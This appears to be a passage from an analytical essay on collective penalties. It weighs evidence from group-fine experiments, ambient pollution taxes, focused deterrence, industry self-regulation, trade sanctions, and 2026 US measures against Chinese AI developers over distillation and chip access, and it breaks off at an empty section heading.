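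Whether such violence works does not determine whether it is lawful. Lyall calls the shelling of civilians a war crime, although he found that it reduced attacks. He warns that campaigners who oppose such tactics only on the grounds that they are ineffective will be wrong in at least some wars. The treaty ban on collective punishment makes no exception for reprisals that work, so it would have prohibited killing the men of Kerdilia even though their deaths quieted the region for a winter.

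## Whether groups under shared penalties restrain their members

After the Germans shot the men of Kerdilia, neighbouring villages set up watch posts and handed over partisans. Defenders of group penalties hope that much milder threats will lead to similar mutual policing. Wartime records rarely show who would have offended without the threat, but in a laboratory, researchers can see every choice and change one rule at a time.

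Most of the experiments use the kind of common-fund game that Chen and colleagues modelled, in which the group earns most if everyone pays in but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

### One offender, three fines

Chapkovski, in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, ran such a game at Columbia University with 108 students, who stayed in the same groups of three for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token paid into the fund returned half a token to each member. A computer checked each group in about one round out of three. If it found that someone had paid in 10 tokens or fewer, it took 7 tokens either from that player alone or from all three. In some groups, players could then penalise each other, giving up one token to take two from someone else.

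Contributing the required 11 tokens cost a player 5.5, while the expected fine for being the only one to hold back was about 2.3. The fine alone was therefore too small to deter a selfish player, and compliance depended largely on whether members put pressure on each other.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Only the offender fined | Whole group fined |
|---|---|---|
| Players could not penalise each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
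| Players could penalise each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Players gave more when they could penalise each other, but contrary to Chapkovski's prediction, group fines did not add to this effect. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants called group fines unfair, and players who considered their own rule fairer tended to give more.

The difference of 1.3 tokens in the bottom row comes from only 19 groups. The test of this difference also appears to treat each round as a separate observation, although the same people played all 15 rounds. A regression that allows for repeated choices shows no clear effect of group fines across the four conditions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that group fines failed to help than that they did harm. Men gave more under group fines and women gave less when players could penalise each other, but Chapkovski had not set out to test this.

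Players were also anonymous and could not talk, so they could only punish each other afterwards. Marines who live together can do much more, but the former marine whose account appears on EconLog says they rarely did. When a sergeant punished a platoon for one man's drinking, the others resented the sergeant and tended to support the drinker. A reader with military experience replied that new units were more likely to blame the offender, while established ones blamed the person in charge. If so, people who know each other best may be the least willing to police each other for an outsider.

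### Agreeing to the penalty in advance

Group penalties worked better when members could commit to them beforehand. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, put 316 people into groups of four for 50 rounds. Each player either kept 20 tokens or gave them all to the group. Each gift earned every member, including the giver, 10 tokens, so giving cost the giver a net 10 tokens and earned the group 40 in total.

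Everyone learned the group's total, but each player's information about any other player was wrong 40% of the time. So the players knew when someone had held back but could not be sure who, much like an authority with a set of suspects.

The experiment compared penalties on individuals with penalties on the whole group. Players in some groups decided on punishment after seeing the results, while players in others could commit to it before anyone chose whether to give. The group penalty took 20 tokens from every member, twice what a player gained by not giving. The computer picked one member's decision at random and applied it to all four.

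| Share of players giving in the last ten rounds | Punishment decided afterwards | Option to commit beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on individuals | 28.7% | 49.7% |
| Penalty on the whole group | 29.7% | 66.3% |

(Another comparison in the article, which includes all the groups that could commit to a group penalty, puts the last figure at 62%.)

About 34% of players gave when there was no punishment, and a group penalty that members could only choose afterwards did not raise that share. Players had little reason to expect that penalty, since whoever ordered it also had to pay. The committed group penalty applied automatically if even one member held back. It wasted less money than committed penalties on individuals. Because the signals were so unreliable, those individual penalties often hit players who had given.

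Because one member's decision was chosen at random, we can also test the penalty itself more fairly, by comparing groups in which equally many members wanted the penalty but only some got it.

| Members in favour | Giving with the penalty in force | Giving without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 55% | 44% |
| 2 of 4 | 76% | 43% |
| 3 of 4 | 92% | 56% |

With only one member in favour, the difference could be due to chance, and members earned slightly less with the penalty than without it. This suggests that a group penalty works poorly when most members do not want it. But the members who voted for it were already more cooperative, so the table cannot isolate the effect of consent. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a binding decision from that of knowing the penalty in advance. Duell and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier study by Nalbantian and Schotter,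 in which the experimenters imposed a similar penalty and contributions declined over time.

The players under a group penalty could not talk to each other or penalise anyone individually. They cooperated because each knew that one person holding back would get everyone penalised. The study therefore supports group penalties that members have accepted, but it does not show members policing each other.

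### Taxing every polluter for the total

Economists have studied a similar problem in rivers, where an inspector can measure the fertiliser in the water but often can't tell which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed what economists now call an ambient tax, and published the best-known version in 1988. Each suspected polluter's payment *T* depends on the total pollution *x* and a limit *L*:

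- If *x* is above *L*, then *T* = *t*(*x* − *L*) + *k*.
- If *x* is at or below *L*, then *T* = *t*(*x* − *L*), which is zero or negative, so the polluter receives money.

Here *t* is a rate per unit and *k* is a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. The regulator can use either part alone and can set different amounts for different polluters.

Suppose five farms share a river with a limit of 100 kilograms of runoff. Each farm pays $10 for every kilogram above the limit plus a fixed penalty of $500, or receives $10 for every kilogram below it. If the river carries 120 kilograms, each farm pays $10 × 20 + $500 = $700. If it carries 90, each farm receives $100. A farm that cuts its runoff by 10 kilograms is $100 better off whatever its neighbours do. If the cut also makes the river 5 percentage points less likely to exceed the limit, the farm saves another 0.05 × $500 = $25 on average. The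 farm gains on average if the cut costs less than $125.

The rate *t* works like Cooter and Porat's rule that every factory pays for the whole excess, so the farms don't have to watch each other. But a farm may pay because of heavy rain or careless neighbours, and under a uniform tax a farm that does more than its share gets no extra reward. The regulator must also estimate each farm's costs and how its runoff affects the river.

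In laboratory tests of the tax, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that total emissions came close to the best level for society when players could not talk to each other. When they could talk, emissions fell considerably below that level, so they gave up production worth more than the damage it would have caused.

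Cooter and Porat had the same worry about Segerson's subsidies, because a group acting together counts everyone's payments. If each of the five farms pays $10 for a kilogram that does $10 of harm, farms that collude would spend up to $50 to remove it. Reducing the rate to $2 per farm would give a colluding group the right incentive, but a farm acting alone would then save only $2 by removing the kilogram. The regulator therefore has to know in advance whether the polluters will cooperate.

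*Nonpoint source pollution* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2016) tested the reduced rate with 192 students in groups of eight. The best total for a group was 64 units of emissions, while a group of selfish players would have emitted 152. Some groups could discuss the problem for three minutes after every four rounds.

| Discussion | Average group emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| Free | 85 |
| Compulsory, costing each player 200 points | 91 |
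| After a majority vote, costing supporters 10 points | 90 |
| After a majority vote, costing supporters 200 points | 109 |

Only free discussion produced a clear reduction, but emissions still stayed about a third above the best level. They fell after each discussion and then gradually rose again. The players could make promises but couldn't punish anyone who broke them. Groups voted for discussion on 8 of 16 occasions when it cost supporters 10 points, but only once when it cost 200.

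A regulator might also threaten to impose the tax only if polluters fail to cut emissions voluntarily. Segerson and Wu (2006) analyse such a scheme for an ambient tax, and find that a threat to withdraw subsidies can serve the same purpose. Experiments in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how severe the threatened tax is and whether the polluters can talk to each other.

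### Phosphorus from Florida's farms

Few governments have tried anything like an ambient tax, but Florida has come close. Phosphorus pollution had caused cattails to spread through the Everglades, a vast marsh, and led to a lawsuit, according to Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*. In 1994 the state passed the Everglades Forever Act, which requires the farming district upstream to release 25% less phosphorus than its earlier record would predict.

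Bao (2022), in *Command-Control Versus Market Incentive Policies for Non-point Source Pollution*, describes three main parts of the scheme:

- Every commercial farm has to adopt approved practices, such as stricter control of fertiliser.
- Until 2013, all farms earned credits towards a land tax when the district as a whole beat the target. Farms could earn further credits for their own results.
- If the district misses the target three years in a row, the water authority checks each farm's records and acts against those that have done too little.

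The district missed the target in only one year between 1994 and 2013. According to Florida Politics, farmers have cut phosphorus by an average of 57% since 1996. The reduction reached 65% in the 2026 water year (South Florida Water Management District, 2026).

Shared incentives probably explain little of this success. From 1998 to 2001, the credits could reduce a farm's tax only from $27 to $24.89 an acre. Bao estimates that by 2002 they were cutting phosphorus by about 0.05 pounds an acre, compared with average runoff of about 3 pounds before the scheme. The large reductions continued after the credits expired in 2013. The compulsory practices are a more likely explanation.

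The percentages may also exaggerate the improvement, because they compare actual phosphorus with an estimate of what would have flowed out under the old practices. Bao found a smaller effect, of doubtful statistical significance, in a comparison with monitoring stations elsewhere, though some of those areas may have had their own clean-up projects.

The authority could also identify culprits, because farms in the district pump their water into public canals at identifiable points, where it can measure what each one releases. The group target is mainly a first test. Individual farms are spared enforcement as long as the district meets it, but face individual punishment if the district repeatedly fails.

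### Boston's threat to whole gangs

Boston tried a harsher form of group accountability in 1996 with a programme called Operation Ceasefire. Researchers had found about 60 gangs with some 1,300 members, who made up less than 1% of the city's young people but had links to at least 60% of its youth murders. Police, prosecutors and probation officers met gang members and told them that if any member killed someone, the authorities would pursue the whole gang.

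They could do this by arresting members on old warrants, disrupting their drug sales, enforcing probation conditions strictly and bringing federal charges with long sentences. Social workers and clergy also offered help to members who wanted to leave the gangs. This approach, which criminologists call focused deterrence, was meant to give members a reason to restrain each other and an excuse to back out of a fight.

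The police might know who had fired, so Ceasefire was not always a response to an unknown culprit. The penalties were also less collective than the threat. A killing brought every member closer attention, but prosecutors still had to prove each person's own drug dealing or probation violation. A member who had broken no laws had much less to fear than an innocent suspect under a group fine.

*Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (Braga, Kennedy and colleagues, 2001) estimated that the programme reduced youth murders by 63%, from about 3.5 a month to 1.3. Reports of gunfire fell by 32% and gun assaults by 25%. But violence was falling across the United States at the time. *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?* (Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer, 2005) compared Boston with other large cities and could not rule out that Boston's larger decline was due to chance,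 partly because the number of murders was small.

Boston later revived the programme, which allowed a better comparison. Braga, Hureau and Papachristos (2014), in *Deterring Gang-Involved Gun Violence*, matched gangs that received the warning with similar gangs that did not. Shootings involving the warned gangs fell by 31% relative to the unwarned gangs.

*Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2018) reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence programmes and found a moderate reduction in crime overall. The effects were largest in programmes aimed at gangs and other criminal groups. However, none of the evaluations used random assignment, and those with better comparison groups found smaller effects.

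This is good evidence that focused deterrence can reduce shootings, but weak evidence that gang members restrained one another. The arrests took some violent people off the streets, and others may have accepted help or feared prosecution for their own crimes. To isolate the effect of group accountability, a city could give two sets of gangs the same warnings, police attention and services, but threaten to punish the whole gang in one set and only the killer in the other. The evaluations in the review compared whole programmes instead.

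### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies are the clearest example of an industry restraining its own members, and some writers want AI developers to copy their self-policing. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Everyone knew which company ran the plant, but the accident threatened all the others with stricter rules, public hostility and possibly the end of their business. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

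INPO sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years, and many of the inspectors come from other operators. They watch the staff at work and give the plant a confidential grade from 1 to 5. INPO then reveals the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered INPO's assessments when setting premiums.

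In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees shows how much this pressure depended on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO's peer inspectors had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a letter condemning its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

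The companies also share the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator currently insures each of its sites for $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. This is compensation rather than punishment, and it applies even though everyone knows whose reactor failed.

The shared bill gives a company some reason to care about other plants, but not a very strong one. Suppose each of 90 other reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident large enough to require the full contribution. The owner of a single reactor then expects to pay about 0.009 × $158 million = $1.4 million a year, but it could lose the use of its entire plant if it lost its licence because of public anger.

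The timing also suggests that sharing losses was not enough to make the companies police one another. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but the companies set up their inspectorate only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident did not trigger the payments, because ordinary insurance covered the claims.

American plants ran more reliably and had fewer serious incidents in the decades after 1979. INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because the commission also tightened its rules and companies improved training and equipment. Both INPO's peer inspectors and the commission missed a danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid.

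### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian companies responded with a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to reduce pollution, prevent accidents and listen to people living near their plants.

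*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

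A company could join, enjoy the better reputation and leave the expensive changes to others. In the early years, members mostly reported on their own progress, and the association did not publicly expel anyone for falling short. It began to require outside certification only in the 2000s.

The Responsible Care programme may even have weakened the shared penalty that led to its creation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began. Investors apparently treated the programme as a sign that other members were safer. Members therefore had less to lose from a competitor's accident, whether or not the programme had made anyone more careful.

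### What the nuclear operators could do

Companies in both industries feared that one company's disaster would harm the whole industry, so this fear alone cannot explain why only one of the two built a strict inspectorate.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A few dozen | Well over a hundred |
| How members saw each other's conduct | Inspections inside every plant | Mostly self-reporting |
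| Pressure on poor performers | Grades shown to other chief executives, and insurance costs | Persuasion, and expulsion in theory |
| Regulator | Could shut a plant for unsafe operation | Enforced pollution laws but not the code |

With only two industries to compare, we can't tell which difference mattered most. The laboratory results suggest that a way to penalise members matters, since Chapkovski's players contributed more when they had one and Sarr's players kept drifting back to higher emissions without one. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a company may ignore its peers until a regulator backs them up.

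Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced accidents, even though their other study found that it did not reduce pollution. This may be because accidents are more visible. An explosion attracts attention and can damage the whole industry's reputation, while a gradual increase in emissions may go unnoticed.

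The effect of group size is less certain. Parisi and Dari Mattiacci expected members of larger groups to police each other less, but a larger group also has more people who can punish an offender. In Chen and colleagues' model, medium-sized groups do worst because holding back is more tempting than in a small group and fewer people can punish it than in a large one. In field observations from a Chinese nature reserve with shared fines, however, medium-sized groups did best.

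## Country-wide and sector-wide trade sanctions, including those on Chinese AI firms

A customs officer can't tell from a solar panel who controls the factory that made it or how the factory treats its workers. Trade law therefore often treats every exporter from a country or region as suspect. Some of these laws let a firm clear itself by supplying the missing evidence, so they are a practical test of exempting suspects who prove their innocence.

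### One duty for exporters that cannot prove their independence

Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, and the importing country may charge a duty to close the gap. The US Commerce Department usually sets such duties exporter by exporter. For China, it presumes that the state controls all exporters, so it treats them as one company and charges them one rate. It does this partly because evidence is missing, and partly because a state that did control them all could send everything through whichever exporter had the lowest duty.

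An exporter gets a separate rate by showing that no law puts its export business under government control, and that in practice it does four things for itself:

- sets its export prices;
- negotiates and signs its contracts;
- chooses its managers;
- keeps its earnings and decides how to use them.

The difference can be enormous. In 2012 Commerce set these dumping rates for Chinese solar cells:

| Exporter | Rate |
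|---|---|
| Trina, examined individually | 18.32% |
| Suntech, examined individually | 31.73% |
| Several dozen others that proved their independence | 25.96% |
| Everyone else in China | 249.96% |

Proof of independence saved an exporter $2.24 million on a $1 million shipment, but it didn't clear the exporter of dumping. Commerce had examined only two companies in detail, and it charged the other independent companies a weighted average of those two results. They were still treated as a group, though a smaller one, so even a firm that had never dumped a panel paid 25.96%.

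The country-wide rate is so high partly because Commerce assumes the worst about firms that don't answer its questions. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that country-wide rates on Chinese goods averaged about 98%, while Chinese companies with their own rates paid about as much as exporters from market economies.

In *How Do Exporters Respond to Antidumping Investigations?*, Lu, Tao and Zhang (2013) used Chinese customs records to study how exporters responded to US antidumping investigations. Exports of the affected products to the United States fell substantially, mostly because many firms stopped selling there. Those that stayed cut their exports only modestly. Less productive exporters were the most likely to leave, and they were not necessarily the ones that had dumped.

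Exporters to Europe came closer to policing one another. In 2013 the European Union let Chinese solar companies avoid duties if they jointly accepted a minimum price, and a Chinese trade association helped administer the deal. Two years later the European Commission removed three companies for breaking the terms. The Commission had to catch the violations itself, and it punished the companies individually.

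A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2016 that the American presumption broke the rules on anti-dumping duties, which generally entitle each known exporter to its own rate, but the United States kept the presumption.

### Goods from Xinjiang

Under a law in force since June 2022, American customs officers presume that forced labour was used in anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, or by a listed company elsewhere. An importer can get a shipment released by showing that nothing in it came from Xinjiang or a listed company, or by providing "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work on anything that did.

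The first way requires paperwork, such as invoices that trace a shirt's cotton back to a farm in Texas. The second has been close to impossible. Several international auditing firms stopped inspecting factories in Xinjiang in 2020 because workers could not speak freely. Customs is not known to have granted any exceptions of this kind in the law's first two years.

By mid-2025 customs had held up more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion. Supply chains had begun to shift away from Xinjiang before the law took effect. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) estimated that the region's share of the world's polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, fell from 45% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. It also found that manufacturers were running separate production lines, one without Xinjiang material for the American market and one with it for other markets.

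That keeps suspect goods out of American shops, but it does little for the workers. Adrian Zenz, an anthropologist who studies Chinese government documents, found that the state's labour transfer programmes in Xinjiang continued after the law took effect. A factory owner there gains almost nothing under the American law by treating workers decently, because the owner cannot prove it and faces the same ban as neighbouring factories. Owners therefore have much more reason to leave Xinjiang than to treat their workers well.

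### Warnings and bans for fishing nations

To combat illegal fishing, the European Union has since 2010 required imported fish to have a certificate from the government whose flag the boat flies. If that government fails to control its fleet, the European Commission issues a warning, known as a yellow card. If nothing improves, a red card follows, and the EU bans all fish caught by that country's boats.

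A careful skipper can't clear his own boat, so he can only either hope that his government reforms or register under another flag. The EU is responding to a known state's failure rather than to an unknown culprit, but law-abiding crews suffer either way.

The threat has changed what governments do. South Korea and the Philippines received warnings and reformed quickly enough for the Commission to withdraw the warnings in April 2015. Sri Lanka, a major supplier of fresh tuna and swordfish, did not reform quickly enough, and the EU banned its fish in January 2015. Sri Lanka then fitted satellite trackers to its offshore fleet and raised its penalties, and the ban ended in 2016. Thailand spent almost four years under a warning, during which it rewrote its fisheries law and started inspecting boats as they entered and left port.

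Not every government gave way. The EU banned Cambodian fish in 2014, and the ban was still in force ten years later. Cambodia had little to lose because it sold little fish to Europe. Reforms don't always last, either. In December 2024, almost six years after the warning ended, the lower house of Thailand's parliament voted to loosen parts of the new law.

Nobody has a good comparison group of similar countries that the EU did not threaten, so these cases can't show how much illegal fishing the threat prevented. They do suggest that governments responded because each knew what it had to change, had the power to change it, and saw others regain access after making changes.

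| Measure | What the authority cannot easily see | How an innocent firm clears itself |
|---|---|---|
| Country-wide dumping duty | Whether the state controls an exporter | Proves its independence, but may still pay the average rate |
| Xinjiang presumption | Whether workers are free to refuse | Traces its materials to somewhere else |
| EU fishing ban | Where and how each boat fished | It can't, unless its government reforms |

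### Innocent dairies after the melamine scandal

Buyers can punish a whole country without any law requiring it. In 2008 Chinese inspectors found that suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make it seem richer in protein. Six babies died and roughly 300,000 fell ill. Inspectors tested infant formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them.

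Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, followed Chinese dairy exporters through the scandal. The export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the wider industrial trend. For firms with no contamination, the fall was 64% as large, or roughly 54%.

More troubling, firms that inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had inspected. Foreign buyers gave no weight to clean test results, probably because the Chinese government had issued them. It had earlier exempted Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, from routine inspections. An exemption from punishment therefore depends both on the firm's innocence and on whether others trust whoever certifies it.

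The study measured sales, so it doesn't settle whether innocent dairies responded by watching their competitors. But the best-known change in the industry was that large dairies bought or built their own farms, which protected each company's own milk but not its rivals'.

### Russia: damage without much change in behaviour

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU limited long-term credit to major Russian banks, energy companies and arms makers, and banned exports of some oil technology to Russia. After the full invasion of 2022, they extended export bans to much of the economy. The government responsible was known, but the sanctions also harmed private Russian firms because of where they operated or what industry they were in.

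In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2020) found that companies hit by the first round of sanctions lost about a third of their employees and more than half the value of their assets, compared with similar firms. Firms that the Russian government considered strategic did better because the state protected them. In *Sanctions and Misallocation*, Nigmatulina (2023) found that state support more than made up for the lost capital of many sanctioned firms, which shifted the cost to the rest of the economy, including unsanctioned companies.

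The later export bans made goods dearer more than they made them disappear. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the price of restricted goods by 87% for Russian buyers since 2021, but by only 9% for other customers. A part that cost $100 in 2021 would then cost a Russian buyer $187 and anyone else $109. With the same budget, the Russian buyer gets about 42% fewer parts. That weakens an army, and it may be reason enough for the bans. It is not the same as persuading a government to stop, and eight years of sanctions did not prevent the invasion of 2022. (They may have prevented something worse in between, which nobody can test.)

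Individual targets sometimes changed their behaviour. In January 2019 the United States lifted sanctions on Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, after the billionaire Oleg Deripaska gave up control of it. Britain removed the banker Oleg Tinkov from its sanctions list in 2023, after he condemned the war. Both men could see how to get these sanctions lifted and had the power to do it. A Russian machine-tool maker who opposed the war could not escape the export bans, because they applied to the whole country.

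### Accusations and threats against Chinese AI developers

The American measures against Chinese AI companies in 2026 include examples of nearly every approach so far. Much of the dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly distil their own models, but American companies object when a competitor distils theirs through large numbers of disguised accounts.

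In June, the US administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which bars exporters from selling controlled American technology to listed companies without a licence. A panel of several government departments had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

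The threats resumed a month later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. It called the American approach "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It also complained of a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) also reports that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

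On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the companies often went through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", which hid who was sending the requests.

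The agencies believed they knew who had done it, so they were not dealing with an unknown culprit among a list of suspects. But the same document also accuses "the China-based AI sector" of adopting distillation as a strategy, which extends the charge from six firms to every firm in the sector.

The published evidence also contains an inconsistency. The agencies say DeepSeek's extraction took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. The mistake may only be in the dates, but a company facing sanctions would still want a chance to point it out.

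### October: penalties for named companies

The government did not immediately impose sanctions for distillation. By mid-October, it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer (one that lets anyone download its models) on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

The State Department announced its 19 October sanctions for a different reason. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, had copied confidential AI files from Google while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

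The department sanctioned five entities:

- Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded;
- MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake;
- three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus.

The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The sanctions freeze the property of at least one of the MiraclePlus funds and forbid nearly all transactions with it, according to the Treasury listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

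This punishes identified firms, but the punishment isn't purely individual. Zhisuan is plainly linked to the theft, while MiraclePlus is on the list as an investor. MiraclePlus's other start-ups could lose money or customers because their backer once supported Ding. Those start-ups had even less chance than MiraclePlus of knowing about the stolen files.

The next day the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the reasons mainly concerned security. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and researchers had found weaknesses in its iPhone app.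 The order does not cite the agencies' advisory on distillation.

DeepSeek could fix the app, but it can't change Chinese law. Agencies may ask for exceptions if they have a compelling need. The company has only limited recourse once an order is in place, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

China's commerce ministry treated the order as an attack on all Chinese AI companies. It objected to a ban on AI products "from Chinese companies", as quoted in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The exaggeration serves Beijing's interests, but other Chinese developers might reasonably have concluded that the order was aimed at them too, since they also operate under Chinese law.

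### November: a rule for every Chinese company

The broadest measure took effect on 19 November. Chinese developers had been getting round limits on buying advanced American chips by renting time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

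Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Companies training the most advanced models use tens of thousands. The count combines linked data centres. A small Chinese developer that rents a few dozen chips could lose access because larger Chinese customers use the same site.

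Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on to China. Buyers there can qualify for an exemption if their headquarters are in America. A Malaysian company can't qualify this way even if it has no Chinese customers, so the rule puts non-Chinese firms under suspicion too.

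The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says these measures are meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026), and does not present them as punishment. China's foreign ministry called them economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

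On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users. The chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If adopted, this would again restrict developers because of their country rather than anything they had done.

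Four days later Commerce again named individual companies, adding seven to the Entity List: a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and six firms affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of sending restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The investigation began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Officials had asked Nvidia for its sales records, visited a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Applications for licences to supply the seven now face a presumption of denial, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

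That inquiry took more than two years, while officials can look up a company's parent in an afternoon. This difference helps to explain the appeal of a rule based on headquarters.

### Punishment, burden or prevention

Calling all these measures "sanctions on Chinese AI" hides how little they have in common.

| Measure | Who bears it | Does it depend on the firm's own conduct? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
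| Sanctions of 19 October | Five named entities | Yes for Zhisuan, less clearly for the others | Punishment and deterrence |
| DeepSeek order | One named company and its affiliates | Partly, but largely on location and Chinese law | Prevention |
| Chip rule of 19 November | All Chinese companies that need much computing abroad, and their suppliers | No | Prevention |
| House chairmen's proposal | All Chinese developers of open-weight models | No | Prevention |
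| Entity List additions of 24 November | Seven named firms | Yes, on suspicion | Prevention, with the effect of a penalty |

Only the measure in the first row is clearly punishment, and it has nothing to do with distillation. The chip rule is the closest to a sector-wide sanction. It isn't collective punishment as long as its purpose really is to control who uses the chips, even though uninvolved developers also lose computing power.

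Some of the damage comes from American companies, not the government. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain much of the delay so far, though the same person said it could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

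These forecasts are anonymous, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that week, which it says matches much larger ones. Even if the forecasts are right, a delay would show that the measures hurt, as with Russia, but not that anyone had decided to stop distilling. If Z.AI is late because Anthropic's safeguards block its requests, it has lost the ability to distil but may be just as willing to.

### Can an uninvolved developer clear itself?

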